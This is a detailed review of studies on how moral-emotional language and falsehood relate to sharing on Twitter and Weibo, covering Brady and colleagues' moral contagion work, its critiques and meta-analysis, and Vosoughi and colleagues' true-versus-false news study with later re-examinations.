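Moral words reduced clicks in Upworthy's headline tests, but one class of moral words went with more sharing on Twitter. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, the best-known study of moral language on social media, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They estimated that each additional moral-emotional word, such as "hate", was associated with an increase of about 20% in a tweet's expected number of retweets, and they called the effect moral contagion.

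The name "moral contagion" is a little misleading. Researchers normally call a behaviour contagious if people become more likely to adopt it the more often they encounter it. Brady and colleagues measured how often people retweeted each message, but didn't test whether readers of moral-emotional tweets began to write that way themselves.

### Why the words must be both moral and emotional

Brady and colleagues combined an existing dictionary of moral words with one of emotional words. 329 words appear only in the moral dictionary (such as "duty"), 819 only in the emotional one (such as "fear"), and 159 in both (such as "hate").

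They expected these overlapping words to matter most because some emotions are closely tied to moral judgement. People can feel contempt, for example, over an injustice in another country that doesn't affect them personally. The overlap excludes words like "duty", which is moral but not very emotional, and "fear", which is emotional but doesn't imply a moral judgement.

They then used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, to predict each tweet's retweets from the number of words of each type. The model controlled for the user's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the user as a celebrity or public figure, and whether the tweet included a link, image or video. The table gives the incidence rate ratio (IRR) for one more word of each type, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

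| Topic | Tweets | Moral-emotional | Only moral | Only emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 1.19* | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 1.17* | 0.99 | 1.15* |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.24* | 1.04* | 1.08* |

Purely moral words made little or no difference to retweets on any topic. The evidence that purely emotional words are not enough is weaker, because on same-sex marriage they increased retweets almost as much as moral-emotional words did, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

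Whether positive or negative words were associated with more retweets depended on the topic. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. In tweets about climate change, each negative word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive words had no significant association. Most posts about same-sex marriage at the time were celebratory, so people may have retweeted whatever matched the prevailing mood.

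An exploratory analysis of specific emotions gives mixed support to Berger and Milkman's arousal theory. Tweets expressing sadness got fewer retweets on all three topics (average IRR 0.73), as the theory predicts. But tweets expressing anger got more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage, and disgust had no significant effect.

Brady and colleagues did not rate the tweets for accuracy. A later critique of the study described the effect as holding "regardless of the messages' informational quality", but nobody had measured that quality. As with arousal, moral-emotional wording would favour false messages only if they tended to use more of it than accurate ones.

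### Spread within political camps

Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's political leaning from the accounts the user followed. For every tweet, they separately counted retweets by users on the author's side and by users on the other side.

Moral-emotional words affected retweets from the tweet author's own side more than retweets from opponents. On gun control, the retweet multiplier for each word was 1.20 times as large among allies as among opponents, and on climate change it was 1.34 times as large. A word that left retweets from opponents unchanged, for example, would raise retweets from allies by 20% and 34% respectively. The gun control result only just reached significance (p = .049), and the estimate for same-sex marriage was too imprecise to be useful.

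The same message can therefore spread easily in one audience and much less easily in another, and a large retweet count may come almost entirely from people who already agreed with the author.

### Six more collections of tweets

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tested whether the result held elsewhere. They first reproduced it using the 313,002 tweets in Brady and colleagues' released, cleaned data. Brady and colleagues had written that their estimates were almost exactly the same with or without controls, but Burton and colleagues found that removing the controls raised the IRR for gun control from 1.19 to 1.36 and lowered it for climate change from 1.24 to 1.15. The IRR for same-sex marriage fell from 1.17 to 1.08 and was no longer significant.

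They then applied the method to six other collections of tweets. The last column of the table is for a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. Asterisks again mark significant results.

| Collection | Tweets | IRR per moral-emotional word | IRR per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15* | 1.08* |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91* | 1.13* |
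| #MuellerReport | 39,068 | 1.28* | 1.12* |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* |
| Morning after the Brexit vote | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| #WomensMarch | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89* |

Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six collections. These results leave out the original controls because four of the collections lacked the necessary information. When Burton and colleagues added the controls for the other two, the IRR stayed at 1.27 for the Mueller report but fell to 1.01 for COVID-19, which was not significant.

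Some of the failures weaken the original claim more than others. The #WomensMarch collection is so small that its confidence interval runs from 0.77 to 1.38, which includes the original 1.20. The election collection contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show how tweets that spread differ from tweets that nobody shares. The #MeToo and COVID-19 results are harder to dismiss because both collections are large, and the #MeToo estimate is clearly in the opposite direction.

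### Predicting retweets from X, Y and Z

A higher count of the letters X, Y and Z in a message predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, while a higher count of moral-emotional words did so in two. Burton and colleagues had no reason to think that people retweet messages because they contain these letters. They also compared how well the models fitted the data, using a score that penalizes extra predictors. The letter count did better than the number of moral-emotional words alone in five collections, and better than the full model with all three types of word in two.

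Tweet length may be part of the explanation. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, so if they get more retweets, any letter count could appear to predict sharing. Longer tweets also have room for more moral-emotional words, and Burton and colleagues do not list length among the original study's controls. Controlling for the other two types of word would solve only part of this problem.

Burton and colleagues say that moral contagion may well exist and that laboratory work seems to support it. They take their demonstration to show only that a significant result in a huge set of tweets is weak evidence, since a meaningless predictor can pass the same test. They could not test the letters on the original three topics because the raw data lacked the retweet counts their program needed.

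Burton and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on choices that any researcher has to make. A typical tweet gets no retweets but an occasional one gets 100,000, so there is no obvious rule for deciding which tweets are outliers. They reran the analysis of their three largest collections with different sets of controls, and with or without the 10, 100 or 1,000 most-shared tweets. For the two collections with full information, this gave about 40 versions of the moral contagion model.

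Depending on the collection and the version of the analysis, moral-emotional words could appear to increase retweets, reduce them or have no effect. The median IRR across versions was about 1.20 for COVID-19, 1.11 for the Mueller report and 0.98 for #MeToo (calculated from the paper's coefficients). For the letters, the median was above 1 in all three collections, between about 1.04 and 1.07. In the COVID-19 collection, the median version for moral-emotional words matches the original finding almost exactly, but the version with the original controls shows almost no effect.

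Word counts can also be a poor measure of moral language. Burton and colleagues checked the dictionaries against human judgements of which tweets expressed moral views. Given one tweet that did and one that didn't, a model based on word counts would correctly pick the one that did 83% of the time for #MeToo tweets, but 52% for hate speech, which is little better than guessing.

### The original authors' reply

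Burton, Cruz and Hahn's *How Real is Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks?* (2019) was an early version of the critics' argument. The original authors responded mainly with more data. In April 2021, Brady and Van Bavel announced a meta-analysis of all the available evidence, as Hendrix (2021) reported in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. *PNAS Nexus* published the final version, Brady, Rathje and colleagues' *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025).

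The paper combines a direct replication with 849,266 messages and a meta-analysis of 27 studies from five independent laboratories, covering 4,821,006 messages. The team preregistered the replication, fixing the analysis in advance. In the published version, Brady and colleagues put the average IRR at 1.13 per moral-emotional word, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20.

*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* gives slightly different figures in its preprint abstract: an average of 1.12 and a replication result of 1.15. A post that Van Bavel (2025) shared when the paper came out puts the effect at 17% in the larger, preregistered studies. All are below the original 1.20, and according to the preprint, the replication estimated the average effect better than the original study did.

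If each moral-emotional word multiplies expected retweets by 1.12, three additional words multiply them by 1.12³, or about 1.40, so a tweet expected to get 10 retweets would get 14. The multiplier for three words is 1.44 using the published estimate of 1.13, and 1.73 using the original estimate of 1.20. But tweets with three such words are unusual. Burton and colleagues found an average of 0.23 moral-emotional words per tweet in the original data, so the estimate for three words depends on the modelling assumption that each word has the same proportional effect.

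According to the preprint's abstract, a message is "12% more likely to be shared" for each additional word. But the IRR describes the expected number of shares, not the chance of being shared.

The effect on transmissibility is probably also smaller than 13%, because a tweet's retweet count includes people who saw it only through someone else's retweet. In the simple branching model, if the reproduction number starts at 0.5, raising it by about 6% produces 13% more retweets.

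### What the meta-analysis leaves open

The meta-analysis largely answers the objection that moral contagion fails to replicate. The average association across 27 studies is positive, and the team preregistered the replication, so they couldn't choose its most favourable version afterwards. The effect could still be absent or negative on particular topics. Burton and colleagues argued that preregistration alone isn't enough, since a team can commit in advance to one defensible analysis when another would have given the opposite result.

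Replication does much less to answer the objection about causation, because repeating an observational analysis reduces chance error but doesn't remove a bias that all the studies share. The X, Y and Z result replicated in four of six collections, and nobody takes that as evidence that the letters cause retweets.

The original gun control data may contain such a bias. Brady and colleagues collected the tweets over about six weeks in late 2015, during which there was a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. After a shooting, people are likely to write more tweets containing words from the moral-emotional dictionary, such as "kill", and to retweet more news about guns. The words and the retweets would then increase together even if the wording didn't affect whether people shared a tweet.

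Brady and Van Bavel (2025) conclude from a series of experiments that moral-emotional expression plays a causal role in people's intentions to share messages online. Strong partisans and people with more extreme views were more likely to share such messages, even after accounting for how strongly they felt about the issue. Brief attempts to make participants think about their political identity had mixed effects.

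The same experiments suggest why moral-emotional messages spread best among people on the same political side. People saw partisans who shared these messages as more committed to their side, but also as less open-minded and less worth talking to across the political divide. Sharing such a message can therefore improve someone's standing with allies, with little downside if they weren't hoping to persuade opponents.

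This evidence supports a causal effect more strongly than the tweets alone do, but it doesn't establish that the effect is 13% per word, because the experiments measured intentions to share rather than actual shares.

### Measuring moral content with language models

Another response to the critique is to replace the dictionaries. The 2025 meta-analysis paper also reports that moral contagion appeared when the team measured moral-emotional content with GPT-3.5, an older language model. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a short report on work in progress at Oxford, extended this approach by reanalysing the three original topics and the critics' six collections.

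They first compared several methods with human judgements of whether a tweet had moral content. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 72% of the time and the original moral dictionary 68%. The best method, a model trained specifically for the task, reached 76%. The dictionary did better than GPT-4.1-nano at identifying which kind of moral concern a tweet expressed, with 55% against 46%.

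When measured with language models, moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine collections. Some effects were large, with an incidence rate ratio (IRR) of 3.35 for COVID-19 and 3.73 for gun control. For #MeToo, the IRR was 1.92, compared with 0.91 using the dictionary method. Cheng and colleagues conclude that better measurement strengthens the case for moral contagion.

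That conclusion seems premature because the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The language model measured moral content in general, not content that was both moral and emotional. The dictionary figures are also inconsistent. Most of the figures for the critics' collections match the published results for moral-emotional words, while those for the three original topics match the results for purely moral words.

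The units probably also differ. If the language model labelled each tweet as moral or not, as in the accuracy test, then an IRR of 3.35 compares a tweet with moral content to one without, whereas a dictionary IRR gives the effect of one additional word. The report shows that results can change a great deal with the method of measurement, but the reanalysis is observational and does not rule out a shared cause such as a major news event.

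### Blame and moral contagion on Weibo

Some topics seem not to follow the average pattern at all. Li, Wang and Cao (2025), in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, looked for such topics on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. They reasoned that people tend to get angry when they blame an individual and feel sympathy when they blame a system, so moral-emotional words should help posts spread most in stories about individual misconduct.

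They analysed 189,872 posts about 105 events. They used stories about police officers and other front-line officials to represent blame on individuals, disputes over education policy to represent blame on the system, and gender-based violence to represent a mixture of the two.

| Topic | Posts | IRR, moral-emotional words | IRR, purely emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line officials | 23,730 | 1.337 | 1.061 |
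| Education policy | 97,731 | 1.037 | 1.022 |
| Gender-based violence | 68,411 | 0.844 | 1.118 |

These figures give the effect of one more word per 100 characters, so a 200-character post would need about two more words to show it. They can't be compared directly with the meta-analysis's figure of 1.13 per word.

Even the small effect for education policy came mostly from a minority of very active accounts, one of which had posted 380 times. Among users with a single post on the topic, the IRR was about 0.97. Brady and colleagues had run similar checks on their Twitter data, where 30% of users had more than one tweet, and their results held up.

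Moral-emotional language increased reposts most for unverified users, especially in stories about officials, and had little or no benefit for verified accounts. Li and colleagues suggest that audiences expect media and institutional accounts to sound neutral and trust them less when they don't. For unverified users writing about officials, the predicted number of reposts rises so steeply that the chart's axis is in millions. Those predictions shouldn't be taken literally, since they come from extending a multiplicative model to posts packed with moral-emotional words.

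Blame is only one possible explanation for the differences between topics. Li and colleagues inferred blame from the subject of each event and did not ask readers whom they blamed. Weibo's moderation could produce a similar pattern. The authorities tolerate some criticism but try to prevent large-scale collective protest, so the platform may restrict angry posts about a national policy more than those about one police officer.

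The negative result for gender-based violence is the most interesting because it resembles the one for #MeToo on Twitter. In the 2019 version of their critique, Burton and colleagues found that purely emotional words in #MeToo tweets were associated with 13% more retweets, and moral-emotional words with 11% fewer. The two studies used different languages, dictionaries and platforms, which makes a coincidence less likely, but neither tested why people shared these messages less.

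The effect may depend partly on which emotion the words express. In a separate analysis of the Weibo posts on gender-based violence, moral-emotional language that expressed fear was associated with more reposts (IRR 1.314), even though moral-emotional words as a whole were associated with fewer. Li and colleagues take this as support for the arousal theory. But they had to leave out anger, the emotion their explanation about blame depends on, because words expressing it were too rare in their data.

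## True and false news on Twitter, 2006 to 2017

Vosoughi and colleagues compared news known to be true with news known to be false on a large scale, and found that false news spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly. None of the studies of emotion, negative wording or moral language made this comparison.

The project grew out of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, when Vosoughi realized that much of what he was reading on Twitter was false, according to an MIT news article about the paper (Dizikes, 2018). Twitter funded the research and gave the team access to its full archive. Deb Roy, one of the three authors, was Twitter's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017.

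### Finding the rumours

Vosoughi and colleagues defined news as any claim asserted in a tweet, whoever posted it. They took their verdicts on whether claims were true from six fact-checking websites: Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, TruthOrFiction, Hoax-Slayer and the urban legends pages of About.com. They chose not to sort news by the reliability of its source because Americans disagree about which sources are reliable.

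The researchers converted each site's verdict to a five-point scale, then grouped "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true", and counted the middle rating as mixed. When two sites investigated the same rumour, they agreed 95% to 98% of the time, and one never called it true when the other called it false.

People often answer a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check, so the team used these replies to find the rumours on Twitter. They collected about 500,000 English-language tweets that linked to one of the six sites, kept the direct replies, and traced them back to the original tweets. Software compared each original tweet with the headline of the fact-check. The team discarded poor matches, accepted very close ones and inspected the rest by hand. They then searched the archive for other original tweets with the same image, link or text, and collected all the retweets.

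This produced about 126,000 cascades, in which roughly 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times. The cascades date from October 2008 to December 2016, a shorter period than the "2006 to 2017" in the paper's abstract. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's supplement.

| Verdict | Rumours | Cascades | Average users per cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1,699 | 82,605 | 43 |
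| True | 490 | 24,409 | 8 |
| Mixed | 259 | 19,287 | 16 |

False rumours outnumber true ones in the data by more than three to one, but that doesn't mean most news on Twitter was false. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so the true rumours are disputed claims that turned out to be right. Accurate reports that nobody disputed would not be included.

### How far and how fast

The best-known result is that the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. "Reached" here means that people tweeted or retweeted the rumour, so many more will have seen it. The largest false cascade in the main dataset had 46,895 users, less than half the upper figure, and the largest true one had 1,649.

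The supplement's counts imply that 61% of false cascades and 75% of true ones got no retweets. False cascades averaged 43 users and true ones 8, largely because a small number of false cascades were huge. In the simple branching model, a small difference in the reproduction number, R, is enough to produce this gap. An R of 0.88 gives an average of about 8 users, and an R of 0.977, which is 11% higher, gives about 43.

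True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10 retweet steps. These multiples deserve less weight than they usually get, because they rest on few true cascades. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so the comparison at 1,500 includes only the few that reached between 1,500 and 1,649. The article gives the maximum depth for true news as 10 steps and the supplement gives it as 12, so very few true cascades can have reached depth 10 either.

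The deepest false cascades are rare too. The article reports that the top 0.01%, about eight of the 82,605, went more than 19 steps from the original tweet. Measured depth also depends on how the retweet tree was inferred.

Cascades of the same rumour tend to spread similarly, so 24,409 true cascades contain much less information than 24,409 unrelated ones would. Vosoughi and colleagues widened their standard errors to allow for this. False and true cascades then differ in average size (on a logarithmic scale) by about 2.4 standard errors, which passes the usual significance threshold of about 2, but they differ in average structural virality by only about 1.1. The evidence that false cascades were larger is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that they spread more from person to person is weaker than the paper's tiny p-values suggest.

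These results all describe individual cascades, and one rumour can have many. A larger fraction of true rumours than false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, so a few true claims were popular in a way that cascade size does not measure. An earlier Facebook study by Friggeri and colleagues, covering about 4,000 rumours, found that true rumours had more shares per rumour than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge this in a note, but reply that the Facebook study was smaller and did not cover the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares per rumour need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread.

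In their own data, false rumours still involved more users than true ones when each rumour's cascades were added up. Both kinds averaged about 50 cascades per rumour, but the average false rumour involved about 2,075 users and the average true one about 413, counting users once for each cascade they joined.

### Political news

Politics was the largest topic, with about 45,000 cascades. False political news spread the most, reaching more than 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false news reached 10,000. The percentages below are calculated from the supplement.

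| Type of news | Cascades | With at least one retweet | Users in the largest cascade | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, political | 27,600 | 63% | 46,895 | 24 |
| True, political | 9,520 | 37% | 1,649 | 12 |
| False, other topics | 55,005 | 26% | 35,016 | 17 |
| True, other topics | 14,889 | 18% | 1,647 | 10 |

False news spread more than true news among both political and non-political rumours, so the general result isn't only due to false rumours being more political. But topic also mattered a great deal. A true political rumour was more likely to be retweeted than a false rumour about something else. Falsehood clearly mattered more than topic only among the very largest cascades.

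### The spreaders and the 70% figure

Vosoughi and colleagues found that users who spread false news had fewer followers, followed fewer people, were less active, had joined Twitter more recently and were less likely to have a verified account than users who spread true news. The differences were small, but all of them should have helped true news, so they don't explain why false news spread further.

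Most people who started cascades started only one. But a single account started 4,717 false cascades, nearly 6% of all the false ones. The most prolific source of true cascades started 928.

The team then used logistic regression to estimate the chance of a retweet, controlling for the original poster's followers, accounts followed, activity, account age and verified status. The claim that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted comes from this model. According to the supplement, it reflects an odds ratio of about 1.71 (e^0.535, where 0.535 is the coefficient for falsehood), comparing false tweets with true and mixed tweets together. Verified status had a larger odds ratio, 4.16.

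The regression behind the 70% figure can't measure how much more likely a person who sees a false tweet is to pass it on. It used 3,724,197 observations, which the supplement calls "impressions" and describes as cases where a retweet could have happened. A count of everyone who saw these tweets would be far higher, since each tweet went out to all of its author's followers. The number of observations is very close to the total number of participants in the true and false cascades, 3,727,692, so each observation may be one tweet or retweet, and the outcome may be whether anyone retweeted it further.

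Retweets also weren't rare in these observations, since the model's reported fit implies that they happened at least 17% of the time. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise a 17% chance to about 26%, making a retweet 52% more likely. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Truth About False News* (2018) and Dizikes's article both present the 70% as an increase in likelihood, and most readers will have understood it that way.

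### The novelty test

Users' characteristics couldn't explain the result, so Vosoughi and colleagues turned to the content. They suspected that false news was more novel than true news. New information can be more useful for making decisions, and sharing it can bring status. "People who share novel information are seen as being in the know," Sinan Aral told Dizikes.

To test this, they randomly selected 4,769 users, of whom 3,870 had retweeted false rumours and 899 had retweeted true ones. They then sampled 24,577 tweets from the accounts these users followed, all posted in the 60 days before the retweet, to compare each rumour with what its sharer could recently have seen.

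The comparison used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, trained on 10 million tweets. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "vote", "senator" and "poll", and treats each group as a topic. It then describes each tweet as a mixture of topics. This model had 200 topics, so it represented each tweet as 200 proportions that add up to 1.

Vosoughi and colleagues measured the distance between a rumour's mixture and that of the background tweets in three ways:

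- Information uniqueness is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two mixtures, so it's 0 when the proportions match and 1 when the mixtures have no topics in common.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one mixture would predict the other.
- Bhattacharyya distance measures how little the two mixtures overlap, and is also 0 when they are identical.

The formula for Kullback–Leibler divergence is

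D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

where P(i) and Q(i) are the proportions of topic i in the two mixtures and the sum runs over all the topics. Swapping P and Q changes the answer, so the team calculated the divergence in both directions and took the average.

Suppose there are only two topics, politics and health, and a user's recent tweets are 90% politics and 10% health. The user then retweets a rumour that is 20% politics and 80% health. The divergence of the rumour from the background is

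0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36.

In the other direction it's about 1.15, so the average is about 1.25. A rumour that is 80% politics and 20% health would score only 0.04, because it resembles what the user had already been seeing. The other two measures rank the rumours in the same way:

| Measure | Mostly health rumour | Mostly politics rumour |
|---|---|---|
| Information uniqueness | 0.65 | 0.01 |
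| Kullback–Leibler divergence (averaged) | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.35 | 0.01 |

False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures. The team compared the distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The statistic was 0.457, 0.433 and 0.415 for the three novelty measures, compared with 0.134 for the size of true and false cascades. The difference in novelty is one of the largest in the paper.

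It is less clear that this kind of novelty makes people share. The model compares topics and doesn't measure whether a claim is new. For someone who reads about politics all day, a false report that a senator has died would score as unsurprising, while an old health tip would score as highly novel. The sample is also small, with about five tweets per user representing 60 days of reading.

A bigger problem is that the sample included only users who had retweeted a rumour. Showing that novelty increases sharing would also require data on people who saw the same rumours and did not retweet them. Vosoughi and colleagues write that novel information is more likely to be retweeted, but their analysis shows only that the false rumours users retweeted were further from those users' usual topics than the true ones were. They are therefore right to caution that they "cannot claim that novelty causes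 retweets".

### Surprise and disgust in the replies

A rumour could be novel by these measures without anybody noticing, so the team also looked at how people reacted. They collected replies to 18,645 false and 3,499 true posts and scored them using lists that link about 140,000 English words and 32,000 hashtags to eight emotions.

Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumours expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Surprise showed the largest difference, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.205, followed by disgust at 0.102. The other four emotions were at or below 0.061.

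Vosoughi and colleagues take the surprise in replies as support for the novelty hypothesis, though it may partly be a reaction to falsehood. Someone who replies "I can't believe you posted this" is surprised and perhaps disgusted, but won't help the rumour spread. Replies to false rumours contained 13% more words of disagreement, although such words were rare in replies to both true and false rumours. The team also found many of the rumours through replies that linked to a fact-check, so their data are especially likely to include people objecting.

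The sadness result fits Berger and Milkman's finding that sad articles were less likely to make the most-emailed list, and the disgust result fits Heath and colleagues' work on urban legends. But those studies measured the emotion in the story or in people who might share it. People who reply to a tweet may feel differently from those who retweet it.

### Rumours the fact-checkers missed

Fact-checkers might investigate only false claims that have already spread widely, but investigate true claims regardless of how far they have spread. False news would then appear to spread further than true news even if it didn't. Vosoughi and colleagues tested for this bias with a second sample, chosen independently of the six fact-checking websites.

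The researchers ran a rumour-detection program over about 3 million English-language tweets from June to December 2016 until it had flagged 300 candidates. Three undergraduates threw out 131 that weren't rumours or that one of the sites had already covered. They used ordinary web searches to investigate the remaining 169, which had 13,240 cascades. The students worked separately and didn't know about one another, and all three agreed on 90% of the rumours.

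The result held, with about 27% of the false cascades and 16% of the true ones getting at least one retweet. The largest false cascade had 1,565 users, compared with 128 for the largest true one. The findings were similar when the team used only the rumours on which all three students agreed.

This makes it much less likely that the fact-checkers' choices produced the whole effect. But the test is small, and 169 rumours from one half-year around a US presidential election can't represent a decade of news. The program also detects only rumours that have left a visible trace on Twitter, so, as the paper acknowledges, it may miss claims that never spread.

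### With and without bots

Many people blamed the spread of false news on bots, or automated accounts. Vosoughi and colleagues removed suspected bots before their main analysis, then added them back to see how the results changed.

They identified bots with a tool described in *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016). The tool scores an account from 0 to 1 using more than a thousand features, including its timing, language, followers and retweet patterns. In its developers' tests, it scored a bot higher than a human account about 95% of the time. Using the recommended cut-off of 0.5, the team removed 13.2% of accounts. This is consistent with *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017), which estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

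The table, calculated from the supplement, gives the percentage of cascades with at least one retweet under different rules.

| What the team removed | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 32% |
| Accounts scoring 0.5 or more (main analysis) | 39% | 25% |
| The same accounts and every cascade they started | 32% | 21% |
| Accounts scoring 0.4 or more | 26% | 21% |
| Accounts flagged by a second detection program | 37% | 21% |

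False news stayed ahead every time, even at a cut-off of 0.3, so bots can't account for the whole difference. The gap narrowed considerably with stricter cut-offs, though. A cut-off of 0.4 removes 27% of accounts and 0.3 removes 54%, far more than the likely number of bots, so these cut-offs must have removed many real people. But some bots that favoured false news may also have escaped the usual filter.

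Vosoughi and colleagues also conclude that bots accelerated true and false news about equally, but this conclusion is less secure. Removing bots reduced the average logarithm of cascade size by about 26% for false news and 24% for true news, which is hard to interpret. If the logarithms are base 10, the typical cascade was about 28% larger with bots than without them for false news, and about 15% larger for true news. The margins of error are wide enough that the real effects could be equal. Bots also made up 14% of the accounts in false cascades, compared with 10% in true ones.

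In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) gave bots a larger role. They tracked 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 websites known for unreliable reporting. They classed only 6% of a sample of the accounts as bots, but those accounts posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such articles. Bots were most active in the first seconds after an article appeared, and humans retweeted bots almost as often as they retweeted other humans. The two studies are compatible, because bots could heavily promote particular websites without being the reason one fact-checked claim spread further than another.

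Neither study reveals much about how AI agents would treat true and false messages, because the bots of that period mostly followed fixed rules. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes how bots helped spread false accusations after the Boston bombing by automatically retweeting posts without checking the facts or the source. More sophisticated bots could search for material on a popular subject, post it at the hours a person might and answer simple questions, but their operators decided what they promoted.

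An account that retweets every tweet containing a certain keyword does so whether the tweet is true or false. An agent built on a language model can read a claim, compare it with other information and decide whether to pass it on, and those decisions could favour true messages or false ones. In the 2006 to 2017 data, only the human users made decisions in this way.

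## Re-examinations of the Twitter result

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false news spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. These four findings aren't independent, because a cascade with more users usually has more steps and more users at its widest step. Later researchers tested whether false cascades were deeper and broader merely because they were larger. Critics have also questioned which claims the study covered, how well anyone can reconstruct a retweet tree, and whether emotion explains the difference.

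### Cascades of the same size

In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) subsampled the Twitter cascades so that the true and false groups had matching cascade sizes, then compared their shapes. The differences in depth, breadth and structural virality almost vanished. In a set of slides about this work, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul attributes the difference in speed to size as well.

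The method can detect differences in shape where they exist. When Juul and Ugander also matched the cascades that Goel and colleagues had collected, the differences between petitions, videos, images and news remained.

The simple branching model, in which k people see each share and each passes it on with probability p, shows why a more transmissible message needn't produce cascades of a different shape. The chance that a participant produces exactly c reshares is

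C(k, c) × pᶜ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᶜ,

where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c people out of k. Multiplying these chances for all n users gives the probability of the whole tree. Everyone except the original poster is somebody's reshare, so the reshares add up to n − 1, and the probability of any particular tree shape is proportional to

pⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿᵏ⁻ⁿ⁺¹ × the product of all the C(k, c) terms.

The parts that contain p are identical for every tree with n users, and the last part, which differs between trees, doesn't contain p. So p affects how likely a cascade is to reach n users, but not the shape of the cascades that do.

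In a cascade of three users, where each user has k = 100 followers, both reshares can come directly from the original post in 4,950 ways, or the second can come from the first in 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways. About 67% of three-user cascades will therefore be chains, whether 0.5% or 0.85% of people share the message. Yet the mean cascade is more than three times as large at 0.85%.

Juul makes a similar argument for a standard epidemic model. In his simulations, the shapes of the two sets of cascades matched only when the same kind of process produced both. He and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness".

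Infectiousness here means the reproduction number, R, which is k × p, so a higher R could come from a larger audience (k) as well as a greater willingness to share (p). The users who spread false news had fewer followers, which counts against a larger audience, but follower counts don't measure how many people saw a post. Higher infectiousness also doesn't imply that people believed the false stories. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* suggests that people may have shared them because they were more unusual or striking.

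Matching also can't cover false cascades with more than 1,649 users, because no true cascade was larger than that. Those false cascades made the original result famous, and these data can't show whether a true cascade of 40,000 users would have had the same shape as a false one of that size.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, modelled how many reshares each tweet or retweet in the same cascades received, given the cascade's age and the number of steps from the original post. Sharing declined as cascades aged, more steeply for false rumours, and declined with each step from the original post, more steeply for true ones. They conclude that users follow the herd, reasoning that a crowd that weeded out falsehoods would share false rumours less and less at each step.

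This is hard to reconcile with the matched comparison, because a weaker decline with depth should make false cascades deeper than true ones of the same size. Perhaps the steeper decline with age offsets this effect. Herding is also only one possible explanation of the pattern, because the data don't show why people retweeted.

Their paper describes its 3,724,197 observations as reshares. The regression behind the claim that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted has exactly the same number of "impressions", which supports the suspicion that the 70% doesn't describe the choices of everyone who saw a tweet.

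If true and false news differ only in infectiousness, some popular remedies look less useful. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says that limiting accounts with huge followings, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of shares, would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that specifically make people less likely to pass on false claims.

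### The mistaken refutation of 2022

In March 2022, the journal Science, which had published the original study, wrongly reported that Juul and Ugander's paper refuted it. Daniel Engber, a writer at The Atlantic, then told his Twitter followers that the famous study was wrong and that the reanalysis had received much less coverage.

Engber's tweet collected hundreds of likes and retweets, including comments in German and Italian about the irony (Engber, 2022, *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*). Within a few hours, the reporter, Kupferschmidt, tweeted that he had made a mistake, and Science issued a correction the same day. Engber acknowledged that nobody had debunked the original study.

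Juul and Ugander deliberately chose true and false cascades of equal size, so their matched samples couldn't show whether false cascades were larger. The misreading takes the lack of a size difference in those samples as evidence that there was none before matching. Similarly, comparing the weights of men and women of the same height wouldn't show whether men are taller.

### How well anyone can reconstruct the trees

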